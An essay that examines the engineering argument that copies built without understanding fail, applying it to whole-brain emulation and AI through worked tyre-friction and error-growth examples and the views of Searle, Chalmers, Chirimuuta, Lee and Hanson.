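# Approximate models and the systems they imitate: an engineering argument about brain emulation and AI

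## The argument and the terms it needs

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology that would scan a particular brain and reproduce its workings in software at a chosen level of detail. Nobody has done this for a human brain. One objection comes from engineering practice, where a person who copies a machine without knowing why it works tends to produce something that looks right but fails in use. Those who raise the objection expect copies of brains to fail in the same way. They often extend it to artificial intelligence, where designers have borrowed from the brain since the 1940s.

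Three terms make the objection easier to state. The *target system* is the real thing a model imitates, such as a brain or a tyre. Its *surface behaviour* is the set of inputs and outputs that an observer has checked. Its *underlying principle* is the causal regularity that makes it work and that could be used to predict its behaviour in untried conditions.

Suppose someone who has only ever seen cars from the outside builds one from genuine parts found in a breaker's yard. It has four wheels, doors that shut, a steering wheel in front of the driver's seat and an engine under the bonnet. It rolls when pushed down a slope, and its headlamps may even light. But the builder did not know what the parts were for, so the engine does not drive the wheels and the brake pedal moves a rod connected to nothing. The copy lacks the chain of causes that runs from burning fuel to turning wheels. The builder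 also cannot tell that a missing fuel line matters more than a missing ashtray.

Suppose that someone else casts a tyre in glass, with the right diameter and tread. It might hold the weight of a parked car. But a rubber tyre flattens a little where it meets the road and presses into the rough surface, which gives it grip and cushions bumps. Glass hardly deforms, so the copy slides on the first bend and cracks at the first pothole. The glassmaker reproduced the tyre's form in a material that can't do the work, whereas the car builder used the right materials but connected them wrongly.

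### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument that people draw from such cases runs as follows.

1. A model of a complex system leaves things out.
2. Someone who lacks the system's underlying principle cannot tell which omissions matter.
3. Agreement on observed behaviour does not show that the rest agrees.
4. So nobody should take the model as equivalent to its target.
5. Models of brains, and AI designs, are models of this kind.

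Models leave things out. Tyre engineers use two quite different kinds. In the finite-element approach, as Tire Technology International describes it, the engineer divides the tyre into millions of tiny cells, gives each one material properties and computes how neighbouring cells act on each other. The cells approximate the tyre much as pouring sand approximates pouring water. An empirical model is an equation fitted to the tyre's measured performance, and it doesn't represent the rubber at all.

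An example from the same trade illustrates the claim that ignorance hides the important omissions. Tire Technology International describes a shortcut in which the engineer assumes that all the tread blocks behave alike and models only their net effect, which makes the simulation far simpler. The shortcut is not valid for wet handling. At low speed every block touches the road, but as the car goes faster, water lifts some of them and then all of them, until the tyre has almost no traction. To capture this, the engineer has to model each block separately and run a model of the water at the same time. An engineer who understands what holds a tyre to a wet road knows not to use the shortcut there. Someone with only dry-road measurements could find that the simplified model agrees well with the tyre and have no reason to distrust it.

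A computer's designers have already settled what a copy can safely leave out. The New Atlantis gives the example of a simple computing machine that stores its symbols either magnetically or as colours painted on a paper tape. Both versions have magnetic properties and a colour, and the scheme linking hardware to software determines which one matters. According to the magazine, whole-brain emulation assumes that the brain has the same layers of hardware and software. But nobody designed the brain, so there is no scheme to look up. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists many things beyond neurons and synapses that could prove necessary, including glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones, direct electrical junctions between neurons, and perhaps even the diffusion of signalling molecules. It leaves open whether a neuron-by-neuron copy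 would be enough or whether the copy would have to reproduce individual molecules.

Yet they call the matter "a strictly empirical question", which weakens the premise somewhat. A modeller can build a model, compare it with recordings held back from the fitting, find where the two differ and add what seems to be missing. The novice in the breaker's yard could do something similar by fitting a part and turning the key, though this would ruin some cars. So it seems safer to say that a person who doesn't know the underlying principle cannot tell *in advance* which omissions matter. How serious a limitation this is depends on how easy the tests are to run and whether they include conditions, such as rain, that would expose an omission.

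The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky is a well-known critic of inferring from observed agreement that two systems will agree elsewhere. In his *Failure By Analogy* (2008), an alchemist puts a lemon glaze on a lump of lead. The glaze is yellow like gold, but the lead stays lead. Yudkowsky then makes a much stronger claim, that a single difference in internal structure can void any number of other similarities. Two deterministic computations with the same data and rules must give the same output, but if one bit of the input is changed, the outputs may have nothing in common.

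This is correct about guarantees, but it leaves open how often small differences do harm, which varies a great deal between systems. A car with a dented door drives as well as before, while one wrong character can stop a program from running. A commenter under the post objected that a bird simulated with high enough fidelity will fly in a simulated environment. That also seems right, and it makes the whole dispute about how much fidelity is enough.

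A set of successful tests establishes a *domain of agreement*, the range of conditions in which a model matches its target within a stated tolerance. Even the glass tyre has one, which covers a parked car on a level floor and perhaps a slow roll across the showroom. The domain may extend only slightly beyond the tested conditions, so it is a mistake to assume that the model will match its target far outside them.

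The application to brains and AI combines two rather different things. In 1943 the neuroscientists Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed treating each neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, and argued that a network of these units can perform simple calculations with true and false statements. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces many of the neural networks behind today's most powerful AI to that framework. This all-or-none description of a living neuron leaves out hormones, glial cells and nearly everything else on the list above.

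Whether this is a defect depends on what the network is for. A brain emulation is meant to stand in for the brain, so every omission is a possible fault. A network built to sort photographs doesn't need to match a brain, and its users can check directly whether it sorts them correctly. The argument therefore applies to AI only when someone infers that a design will work *because* it resembles a brain. Yudkowsky attacks this inference in *Failure By Analogy*. The beads of solder on a circuit board look a little like the beads of an abacus, but that resemblance isn't why the board can add.

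### Three conclusions that people run together

"The model is not the real thing" can mean at least three things, and the argument supports them to very different degrees.

Calling a model approximate can mean that it is not *identical* to its target. This is true, but we learn almost nothing from it. Two cars from the same production line also differ, and a buyer who wants a car is content with either one.

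It can mean that nobody has yet shown the model to be equivalent. The premises do support this conclusion, though better evidence could overturn it. The burden of proof falls on whoever proposes the replacement, just as a glassmaker who claimed to have made a tyre would have to show that it worked on a wet road before we fitted it to a car.

Or it can mean that the model can *never* be equivalent. The five steps don't establish this without the further premises that the model omits something necessary and that no improved version could supply it. We can say "never" about a solid glass tyre because we know why tyres grip and what glass does under load. According to the argument, people who model brains lack this kind of knowledge about brains. But a critic who doesn't know which features of the brain matter can't know that software must lack one of them. A critic can still argue for "never"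 from some theory of what minds are, but the spare-parts car and the glass tyre don't support that theory.

People easily slide from "not yet shown" to "never". World of Weird Things' *why simulation is not emulation* (2015), a popular statement of the case, answers readers who had cited a computer simulation of one second of human brain activity as proof that only more computing power was needed. It rightly replies that the simulation was no evidence of equivalence, because it was meant to find out how much power an ordinary computer architecture would need and took no account of how the brain is structured or wired. But the post also claims that a complete map of a brain's connections, a *connectome*, would yield only a frozen snapshot that nobody could run forward, and that making computers more like brains "can only get you so far". These claims need their own evidence, and the one about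 the snapshot is too strong as it stands, because some models built on a connectome can be run. Zanichelli and colleagues report models of the whole fruit-fly brain, built on its connectome, that have predicted neural responses involved in feeding and grooming. These models are still very far from a mind that talks to its visitors, which is what the post had in view.

### Equivalence, simulation and emulation

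Much of the confusion comes from the word "equivalent". Three copies of a mechanical wristwatch, which has a spring and a train of gears, can illustrate the problem.

A small screen that plays a day-long film of the watch's face is *behaviourally equivalent* to the watch for an observer who only ever looks at the face. The term means that the screen's outputs agree with the watch's in every check the observer has made.

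*Functional equivalence* asks for more: that the copy can replace the original in a given role without loss, whatever its material. The film fails a traveller who lands in another time zone and turns the crown, because the film plays on regardless. A quartz watch serves the traveller perfectly well. It would not serve a teacher who wants to show an apprentice how a spring drives a train of gears, so the term has little meaning until one names the role. (As a window display, the glass tyre is a complete replacement for the rubber one.)

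A second watch, built gear for gear to the same drawings, is *mechanistically equivalent* to the original. The same internal causes produce its behaviour, so it also slows as its spring runs down. The equivalence holds at the level of gears, so the grains in the steel don't have to match.

Zanichelli and colleagues base their definitions for brain models on this last distinction, following a framework that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out in 2008. A model is a *simulation* if, given the same inputs and starting conditions, it matches the target's outputs without necessarily reproducing the internal causal dynamics behind them. It is an *emulation* if it matches the outputs by implementing those same dynamics. Both definitions are relative to a chosen level of biophysical detail. Zanichelli and colleagues want a sharp contrast between the two terms, although a strict reader could take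 the word "necessarily" to mean that every emulation is also a simulation. The useful question is whether the model behaves like the original for the same reasons. In these terms, the quartz watch simulates the mechanical one, and the watch built from the same drawings emulates it.

The paper's own example is a large language model, a network trained to predict text, that has been trained on one person's diary. It could reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the memory or report that there was none. The paper explains that a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, so many different brains could have written the same pages. This is a thought experiment, and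 the paper reports no test of it. Still, it adds to the engineering argument by explaining that surface agreement can mislead because the observed outputs contain too little information to identify a single inner mechanism. This reason weakens as the data get richer, and recordings from inside a brain are much richer than a diary.

A copy can have the right kind of mechanism and still be a poor copy. The second watch might have a badly adjusted balance and lose ten minutes a day. Zanichelli and colleagues allow for this by separating whether a model counts as an emulation from how faithful it is. To count, a model must meet a baseline, which they call a *minimal brain emulation*, on dimensions such as the accuracy of its wiring and the variety of its cell types. Faithfulness is a quantitative measure of how closely the model's predictions match the living brain.

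Mitelut (2024), in *A theory of neural emulators*, uses "emulator" differently, for a model that learns to predict behaviour and neural activity from recordings, with no explicit account of mechanism. Such a model is closer to a simulation in the terms above. Mitelut nevertheless proposes that, with enough fine-grained data, these models could become functionally indistinguishable from the animals they model, including in their conscious states. If so, a modeller could reach equivalence without understanding the underlying principle.

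The proposal rests on the conjecture that behaviour and conscious states depend on which neural activity occurs, not on what causes it. Mitelut cites operations on awake patients in which surgeons electrically stimulated brain tissue and produced emotions, visual images and even a felt will to act. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the stimulated brains already had all their machinery. The operations show that crude stimulation can activate that machinery, but not what a model without it could do. Mitelut also holds, however, that an accurate emulator would implicitly capture the brain's causal pathways while learning to predict the brain. On that reading, much of the disagreement with the engineering argument disappears. Both sides can accept that a copy needs the underlying principle, and the remaining dispute is whether training can put it there without anyone understanding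 it.

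## When an approximation is good enough

Every useful model leaves things out, so the first premise of the engineering argument isn't much of an objection by itself. Whether an omission does harm depends on the question the model is used to answer. American Scientist's *Approximating Reality* (2023) gives an example from astronomy. An astrophysicist studying how a star changes over billions of years can reasonably treat it as a sphere, because short-lived disturbances average out over that time. One who studies how sound waves cross the star, to work out its structure and age, can't safely ignore its departures from roundness.

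In *The Brain Abstracted*, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2024) advises anyone who hears details called "relevant" or "irrelevant" to ask to whom, and for what purposes. In her example of a lawn, a sunbather can ignore the differences between grasses, but a stadium groundskeeper has to know them.

### Equivalence within a domain and a tolerance

We can build this dependence on purpose into a definition. Write T(c) for what the target does in condition c and M(c) for what the model does, where both are measurable quantities such as a stopping distance in metres. Let D be a set of conditions, and let δ (delta) be a tolerance. The model is equivalent to its target on D, to within δ, if

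|M(c) − T(c)| < δ for every condition c in D.

The vertical bars mean the size of the difference, regardless of which of the two is larger. Anyone who claims equivalence therefore has to name the quantity, the domain and the tolerance. In practice, the copy's intended role usually determines all three.

Scientific models in general don't match their targets exactly, so accepting an approximate brain model doesn't lower the bar. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, a philosophical paper on what would count as building a second brain, considers the objection that no two natural systems ever match perfectly. It replies by drawing on the philosopher of science Michael Weisberg, who requires only that a target's measured values fall within an accepted margin of error of the model's predictions. A copy should then have to match its original only within a similar margin.

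The definition covers every condition in D, usually infinitely many, and each test checks only one, so tests alone can't establish equivalence across the whole of D. To that extent, premise 3 is correct that agreement on observed behaviour does not show that the rest agrees. For conditions between tests, engineers rely on some reason to expect no surprises, for instance that stopping distance changes smoothly with speed. Such a reason is much weaker beyond the most extreme test, unless it comes from knowing how the system works.

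### The tyre in numbers

Take a wheel that carries a load of 4,000 newtons (N), about a quarter of the weight of a family car, on a rubber tyre with air inside at 220 kilopascals, or 220,000 N per square metre. If we ignore the stiffness of the tyre itself, the air has to carry the load. The tyre flattens until the area touching the road, multiplied by the pressure, equals the load:

area = 4,000 N ÷ 220,000 N/m² ≈ 0.0182 m² = 182 cm².

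This contact patch is a little larger than a postcard. Glass is well over a thousand times stiffer than tyre rubber, so it can't flatten that much. For a solid glass wheel 18 cm wide and 30 cm in radius, standing on smooth concrete, the textbook formula for a cylinder pressed against a flat surface gives a contact strip just over a millimetre long in the direction of travel. The strip's area is about 2 cm², so the pressure is about eighty times higher than under the tyre. On a real road, the glass would touch only the tips of the stones.

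On a smooth floor at low speed, few of the differences between the two wheels show. Both hold up the car and move it forward nearly 1.9 metres per turn, though the rubber one moves it slightly less because it has flattened. The two are equivalent to an observer who accepts a 5 per cent error in distance per turn.

The rubber and the glass behave differently under braking. If the tyre supplies all the grip, a car moving at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2μg) to stop, where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and μ, the coefficient of friction, is the greatest grip available as a fraction of the load. Suppose that μ is 0.8 for the rubber, which is typical for a dry road, and 0.3 for the glass, which is only an assumption for this example.

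| Speed | Rubber stops in | Glass stops in | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 km/h | 0.06 m | 0.17 m | 0.11 m |
| 10 km/h | 0.5 m | 1.3 m | 0.8 m |
| 30 km/h | 4.4 m | 11.8 m | 7.4 m |
| 50 km/h | 12.3 m | 32.8 m | 20.5 m |

With a tolerance of half a metre, the domain of agreement ends at about 8 km/h. We calculated that limit from a formula for friction, without driving the car. Someone who had tested the car only below that speed would have recorded a pass every time.

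The showroom tester could still predict trouble without any theory of friction. The difference is already 11 cm at 3.6 km/h, and by measuring carefully at several low speeds, the tester would find that it grows with the square of the speed and could extend that curve to 50 km/h. Premise 3 is therefore strongest against people who record only whether a model passed, and weaker against those who study the small errors within the tolerance.

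A kerb defeats even the careful tester. Suppose the impact throws 40 kg of wheel and axle upward at one metre per second, which is 20 joules of energy. The average force on the tyre is that energy divided by the distance over which the tyre gives way. Rubber that yields by 2 cm feels about 1,000 N. If glass could yield by a tenth of a millimetre, it would feel 200,000 N, roughly the weight of twenty tonnes, and it would crack long before that. Nothing in the low-speed measurements hints at this, because the glass doesn't begin to fail until it breaks. To foresee it, one needs to know what glass does when something hits it, or to have hit some. (Researchers test neural networks outside their training conditions partly to find failures of this sort.)

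### Errors that grow with time

A model of a brain has to run, and each of its states determines the next, so a small error can compound even if the conditions never change.

Let x be the state of the target and suppose that it changes at the rate f(x). The modeller's version, y, starts in exactly the same state but changes at a slightly different rate, g(y). Two numbers limit how far apart they can drift. The first, ε (epsilon), is the largest error in the model's equations, so that f and g never differ by more than ε in any state. The other, L, measures how strongly the target's own workings can pull neighbouring states apart: if two states are a distance d apart, their rates of change differ by at most L times d. After a time t, the gap between target and model obeys

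|x(t) − y(t)| ≤ (ε/L)(e^(Lt) − 1),

where e is the constant 2.718…

The formula combines two effects. The faulty equations add new error at a rate of at most ε, and the dynamics stretch the existing gap E at a rate of at most LE. The gap therefore grows no faster than ε + LE. If it starts at zero and grows at exactly that rate, it equals the right-hand side of the formula.

At first the bound is close to εt, so errors merely add up. Later the bound grows exponentially. With ε = 0.001 per day and L = 1 per day, it is 0.0017 after one day, 0.15 after five days and 22 after ten. Once growth is exponential, making the equations ten times more accurate delays the bound from reaching any given size by only about 2.3 days.

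The formula gives only an upper bound, so the actual error in an approximate brain run for years may be far smaller than these discouraging figures. Anyone who claims that brain models must drift away from brains needs evidence that brains amplify small differences, and the claim that errors will die out needs evidence too.

### When the prediction fails and the statistics survive

A simple rule shows how badly stretching can damage a forecast. The rule replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), then repeats. Starting from 0.3, the sequence runs 0.84, 0.5376, 0.9943, 0.0225, and keeps jumping around without settling.

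Writing x as the square of the sine of an angle shows why errors grow. Each step doubles the angle, and so doubles any error in it. The error in x also doubles on average, though its growth varies from step to step. After 33 steps, an initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ becomes about 10⁻¹⁰ × 2³³, or 0.86, which is nearly the whole range between 0 and 1, so the prediction is worthless. The equation is exact, so all of this error comes from the starting value. Measuring that value a thousand times more accurately would extend the prediction by only about ten steps.

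Yet much about the sequence stays predictable. From almost any starting value, about 20 per cent of the numbers fall below 0.1, another 20 per cent above 0.9, and only 6 per cent between 0.45 and 0.55. There are exceptions, such as 0.75, which the rule returns unchanged. Two long enough runs will have the same proportions even if they differ at every step after the fortieth.

An error in the rule may destroy the long-run proportions, even though they can withstand an error in the starting value. If we change the 4 in the rule to 3.83, a difference of about 4 per cent, almost every starting value eventually leads to an endless cycle through three numbers, close to 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957. After that, the sequence never goes below 0.1.

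In other systems, errors shrink over time. Under the rule "halve x and add 1", every sequence approaches 2, and each step halves any error. An initial error of 1 falls below 10⁻¹⁰ after 34 steps. If the model's rule is off by up to ε at each step, the accumulated error never exceeds 2ε, because each step also halves the errors left from earlier steps. A house with a good thermostat behaves rather like this, so a crude model of its temperature can stay accurate all winter.

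### Weather, climate and brains

Weather forecasters know much of the relevant physics, but they still can't usefully predict whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon two months from now. Small errors in today's measurements grow until, after roughly two weeks, a detailed forecast has lost most of its value. Forecasters therefore run their models many times from slightly different starting points and look at how far the results spread. Climate scientists estimate things like how warm an average July will be or how often heavy storms will come. These are statistics, like the proportions in the sequence above, so they hardly depend on the exact state of the air this morning. But they depend heavily on the rule, so a climate model with the wrong response to sunlight or greenhouse gases will give the wrong averages however long it runs.

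The brain's own noise suggests a reasonable tolerance for a brain emulation. Neurons are noisy, and a brain that receives the same stimulus twice does not respond in quite the same way. A copy whose responses fall within that natural spread does about as well as the brain could do at repeating itself. This standard is closer to the one we apply to a climate model than to a weather forecast. Predicting exactly what the original would have said on an afternoon next year is like forecasting the weather, and may be beyond any model. It is also an odd thing to require, since the person might have said something else that afternoon after a worse night's sleep.

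An approximate copy is still hard to make. Neurons change with use, so the copy needs the right rule for how experience changes the brain, or it may slowly become a different person. The statistics it reproduces must also be those of the particular person, because a model of what people typically remember and say would not emulate any individual.

It would help a great deal if brains had *scale separation*, meaning a level of description at which finer details can be ignored without changing the behaviour of interest. American Scientist describes how epidemiologists relied on this during the COVID-19 pandemic. They modelled the movement of people through a city or country with equations like those for fluids, and summarised their incomplete knowledge of the virus in a single quantity, the reproduction number. This let them study how the disease spread across large areas without fully understanding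 the virus. The case is also evidence against premise 2, that someone who lacks the underlying principle can't tell which omissions matter, because the epidemiologists needed to understand transmission only at the scale they cared about.

Nobody has yet shown at what level, if any, a brain allows this. The online essay *Is the mind a program?* proposes a strict condition for a simulation that describes only which neurons are firing. It must be possible to predict later firing from present firing, without biophysical information from below that level. This is useful to check, but it requires predicting which neurons will fire and when. If brains amplify small molecular differences, a simulation of firing neurons would fail the condition but might still get the statistics of firing right. To support their claim that nobody can adequately model a complex system such as a brain, Jobst Landgrebe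 and Barry Smith would have to rule out this weaker success as well.

### What a perfect model might still lack

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that even a simulation with no errors could be missing something. He pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, and saw no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand. *The modern phlogiston*, a popular version of the argument in The Conversation, describes a passenger who flies from Melbourne to London in a flight simulator and is still in Melbourne after climbing out.

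This objection does not depend on how accurate the simulation is, since even a storm simulated to the last raindrop makes nothing wet. But a simulated pocket calculator given 7 + 5 returns 12, and that answer is as useful as a physical calculator's. Getting wet requires water, whereas adding requires only that the right outputs follow from the inputs, which is possible in many materials. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* makes a similar point about the AND gate, a component that outputs one only when both its inputs are one. Some AND gates use voltages and others use magnetisation, but both are real AND gates.

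That paper also describes a case between the storm and the calculator, a grid model of a forest fire in which burning trees ignite their neighbours and then leave empty ground. A laptop can run the model by charging and discharging tiny capacitors. Students can act it out on a large chessboard, lighting candles and removing the burnt ones according to the rules. Or they can set out matches close enough for one to light the next, and strike one in the middle. The paper counts only the matches as a *duplicate* of the fire, because only they have both the relevant properties and the relevant causal process. What is relevant depends on the model. A total artificial heart, made of ceramics and metals, duplicates a heart considered as a pump. A heart that researchers have 3D-printed from human tissue resembles the original in its cells and anatomy but can't work as a pump. This is the reverse of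 the glass tyre, where the unfamiliar material is the one that fails.

Searle thought that understanding was more like raining than like adding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese operating a system of water pipes, in which each connection stands for a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man follows instructions for turning the valves, and correct answers in Chinese come out at the end. Searle argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes reproduce the pattern of neuron firings without the brain's power to produce understanding.

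Searle allowed that a program might match a Chinese speaker's answers, and he said that his own desk calculator could calculate without understanding anything. He thought it was an empirical question whether some material other than neurons could have the brain's causal powers. He claimed only that running the right program could never be enough for understanding. Because this claim is about causal powers and conscious understanding, no test of performance could refute it. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, the computer scientist Mark Bishop (2021) asks whether a sufficiently accurate simulation of a brain would have a mind's causal powers, and holds that computation cannot understand anything at all.

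Simulating a thing is sometimes not enough, as with the storm, and sometimes it is, as with the calculator, so the storm example alone doesn't establish that a simulated brain would lack understanding. To put understanding in the same category as the storm, Searle needs his water pipes example, which relies on our sense that pipes couldn't understand. David Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, replies to such intuitions that it seems just as strange for a mass of neurons to produce consciousness, and yet it happens.

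### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers argues that any two systems with the same *functional organisation*, at a fine enough grain, have the same conscious experiences. He defines functional organisation as the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts, regardless of what the parts are made of. This pattern consists of how many parts there are, what states each can be in, and how each state depends on earlier states and outside inputs.

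His argument starts by supposing the opposite, that a silicon copy of him with the same organisation would have no experiences. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace one of his neurons with a chip that responds to electrical and chemical signals as the neuron did. They then replace the other neurons one by one until only chips remain. If he is conscious at the beginning and the silicon copy is not, his experience must either vanish suddenly at some step or fade gradually.

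If experience vanished suddenly, swapping a single neuron could switch a whole field of experience on and off, which Chalmers finds hard to believe. If it faded gradually, there would be someone halfway through the replacement, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe would exclaim about the bright red and yellow uniforms, just as Chalmers would, but see only tepid pink and murky brown. He would be conscious and rational, yet wrong about almost everything he was experiencing. Chalmers concludes that it is much more reasonable to suppose that experience doesn't fade.

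Searle had suggested a worse outcome, in which the patient goes blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers answers that the system has no place for the patient's new belief that he is blind, because the remaining neurons do just what they did before and the chips do what the lost neurons did.

A further thought experiment concerns whether the experiences would be of the same kind. If a red experience in the original were a blue one in the silicon copy, two stages in the series, no more than a tenth of the brain apart, would have noticeably different experiences. If the relevant silicon circuit were installed in the original brain as a backup, flipping a switch between the two circuits should make the experience alternate between red and blue. Yet the brain's owner would notice nothing, because the brain's organisation never changes, and Chalmers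 thinks this absurd.

Chalmers offers this as an argument from plausibility and says it isn't proof. Its weakest point seems to be the assumption that a rational conscious being can't be massively mistaken about its own experience. In support, he points out that people who are falling asleep don't usually think they are wide awake, and that patients who deny their own blindness have impaired reasoning, which Joe does not. But these cases all involve brains made of neurons, so they are weak evidence about a brain that is half silicon. Asking Joe wouldn't settle it either, because his organisation guarantees that he will report bright red whatever he sees.

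For the engineering argument, it matters that Chalmers stipulates that the chip does its neuron's job perfectly. He acknowledges that if silicon can't do what a neuron does, there is no silicon copy with the same organisation, and his principle doesn't apply. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, likewise notes that the principle is compatible with laws of nature under which only neurons, glial cells and the like can have the organisation that consciousness requires. Chalmers's argument is about consciousness, and it gives no reason to expect that anyone could build the chip.

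Chirimuuta objects to this stipulation. In a passage quoted in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, she argues that a perfect input-output equivalent of a neuron would have to be "something more like a duplicate" of it, which would take far more than substituting electronics. The opening of her book gives some reasons to think so. The branches that receive a neuron's inputs produce electrical impulses of their own, and researchers have modelled them as miniature neural networks. A single synapse, the junction between two neurons, contains between 2,000 and 3,000 kinds of protein. If enough of this detail affects what the neuron does, a device that matched the neuron in every condition would need much of the same chemistry.

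Chirimuuta develops the idea in a later paper, *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), where she considers what anyone could feasibly build rather than what a computer could do in principle. A system is *practically medium independent* if some formal description accounts for its observed behaviour and engineers could feasibly run that description in a fundamentally different material. She argues that brains don't meet this condition. Electrical impulses in the brain end in the release of chemicals, and chemical signals depend on the shapes of particular molecules. Processes that exploit the properties of their material save energy, and Chirimuuta thinks that evolution would have favoured them over processes that use more energy but could run in any material. She quotes estimates of about 17 watts for a human brain and about 2 megawatts for a large computing cluster,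 more than a hundred thousand times as much.

This objection concerns performance, not consciousness. Unlike Searle's claim, it could be refuted in a laboratory, by a silicon device that matched the brain's robustness, adaptability and efficiency. Chirimuuta acknowledges that a technical breakthrough could lift present limits, though she thinks it unhelpful to count on one.

The energy figures support her argument less directly than they seem to, since a computing cluster is not built to copy one brain and may be doing many jobs at once. Even if evolution produced an efficient solution that depends on chemistry, it doesn't follow that no other solution could do the same work at a price someone would pay. Her argument is strongest where the role requires low power consumption, as it would for an implant that runs inside a skull. A laboratory with its own power station could accept a much less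 efficient copy of a brain if it only wanted to study it.

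## Whether a brain can be copied without being understood

Even a laboratory with its own power station would have to decide what to include in its copy of a brain. According to premise 2, people who don't know the brain's underlying principle can't decide this well, because they can't tell which omissions matter. Supporters of whole-brain emulation often grant that nobody knows how a brain produces a mind, but think that someone could scan a brain and copy it anyway.

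The economist Robin Hanson, a prominent supporter of brain emulation, told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that the idea is to port the software in a particular human brain to new computer hardware. He compared this with moving a program from an old computer to a new one.

### A machine with a specification

Timothy Lee, a technology writer, thinks emulating a brain is not comparable to emulating a computer. In *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain* (2011), he argues that one computer can imitate another only because people designed both.

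An emulator that lets a laptop run games written for an old console doesn't model the console's transistors. Lee points out that we don't have nearly enough computing power to model a digital machine's physics in detail. The emulator's programmer can skip that physics because the console's specification determines which details matter, just as the designers' scheme did for the machine with magnetic or painted symbols.

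A brain modeller has no specification and must rely on judgement, which Lee expects always to leave out something that affects the whole. Small inaccuracies in each model neuron would then snowball, as they do in a weather forecast. He sees no reason to think that anyone will ever make a functionally equivalent copy of a brain in software. (Lee keeps the word "emulation" for copies of designed machines and calls any model of a natural system a "simulation". In the terms defined earlier, a brain model could be either.)

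Lee is surely right about why old consoles are easy to copy. But a modeller without a specification can still experiment on the system, and some of the model's errors shrink over time, as temperature errors do in a model of a house with a good thermostat.

Commenters under Lee's post also questioned his contrast between perfect copies of computers and rough models of nature. One pointed out that an emulated arcade machine won't reproduce what the original does when a diode fails or the circuit overheats. So the emulator, too, matches the original only under some conditions, and players happen not to care about the others. The same commenter noted that, for some mechanical systems, a simulation with small numerical errors is equivalent to an exact simulation of a slightly different system. If something similar is true of brains, an imperfect emulation would be an exact copy of a slightly different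 brain. The remaining questions would be whether that brain still works and whether it is close enough to the original for the purpose.

### Why a brain might be easier to model than the weather

Hanson replied in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He begins by defining a *signal processor* as a system that maintains a particular relation between its inputs and outputs. A hearing aid, for example, makes faint sounds louder.

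A signal processor such as a hearing aid has far more *degrees of freedom*, or quantities that can vary independently, than it has signals. They include the position and motion of every atom in the device. If all of them could disturb the output, the device would be useless, so it has to keep the few that carry signals largely separate from the rest. Hanson calls this *decoupling*. He allows for occasional exceptions, in which a device deliberately uses random disturbances.

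Brains evolved under heavy selection for processing signals, so Hanson expects their signals to be separate from the rest of their physics too. A weather modeller can't rely on such a separation, because the weather doesn't process signals. On this view, copying a brain requires finding the signal quantities in each part and learning how that part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, but the model can leave out the rest of the physics.

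Engineers build decoupling into digital electronics on purpose. In one family of logic chips that has been in use for a long time, a component treats any input below 0.8 volts as a zero and any input above 2 volts as a one, while its own outputs stay below 0.4 volts or above 2.4. Interference of up to 0.4 volts on the wire between two components therefore does not change the value received, and the second component sends out a clean signal again. Nerve fibres are a little like this, because they regenerate each electrical impulse as it travels. But much of what happens where neurons meet is graded and partly random, and is not cleaned up in this way.

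Hanson's proposal amounts to a claim about scale separation. Let s stand for all the quantities that carry signals in a brain, and h for everything else about its physical state. The next value of s generally depends on both. Scale separation holds to within δ if changing h, while keeping s and the outside inputs fixed, never changes the next value of s by more than δ. A modeller then needs a rule only for s. Even small errors could add up over many steps, so δ must be small enough to keep the total error acceptable for as long as the copy will run.

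The argument gives us reason to expect that such an s exists and is small compared with the brain's full physical state, but we can't work out from it which quantities belong in s. Hanson acknowledges that nobody knows how many there are. Even a comparatively small s could be inconveniently large. A human brain contains roughly 10²⁶ atoms, so a list with one entry for every billion atoms would still have 10¹⁷ entries. At one byte each, they would fill a hundred thousand one-terabyte drives.

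Functions may also be harder to separate in biology than in engineering. A commenter on Overcoming Bias suggested that in living things one part often serves many functions and one function often depends on many parts, whereas engineers have to keep functions separate so that large teams can build and repair things. For example, cells use the molecule ATP to carry energy, but some nerve cells also release it as a signal. A modeller who left out ATP because it seemed to be only an energy carrier would miss that signal.

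### Blows, drugs and errors in common

Hanson offers some everyday evidence that brains tolerate interference. They keep working after a knock to the side of the head. People on moderate doses of drugs that interfere with *neurotransmitters*, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons, can still do most of what most jobs require.

The knock is decent evidence that the exact position of things in the brain doesn't matter much. The effects of drugs are harder to interpret. A tenth of a milligram of LSD can alter what a person sees for hours, so at least some chemical details belong in s. Drugs also act on a brain that still has all its own chemistry, including the processes that push it back towards normal, whereas a model that leaves out a chemical system also leaves out the corrections that system makes.

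In criticising claims about a simulated "cat brain", The New Atlantis questioned the idea that brains are so redundant that low-level errors cancel out. It argued that the errors might just as well add up, as they can in a computer processor that malfunctions at a small but regular rate.

Whether a brain model's errors cancel out depends a good deal on whether they are independent. Suppose that 10,000 neurons together represent how bright a light is, and that a model gets each neuron's response wrong by about 10 per cent. If the errors are independent, some too high and some too low, the average is off by only about 10 per cent divided by the square root of 10,000, or 0.1 per cent. If the model makes every neuron 10 per cent too responsive, the average is off by the full 10 per cent, and adding more neurons doesn't help. Leaving out a hormone because its role isn't understood would probably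 produce the second kind of error, since a hormone acts on many cells at once. Redundancy would then protect the model much less than it does against independent errors.

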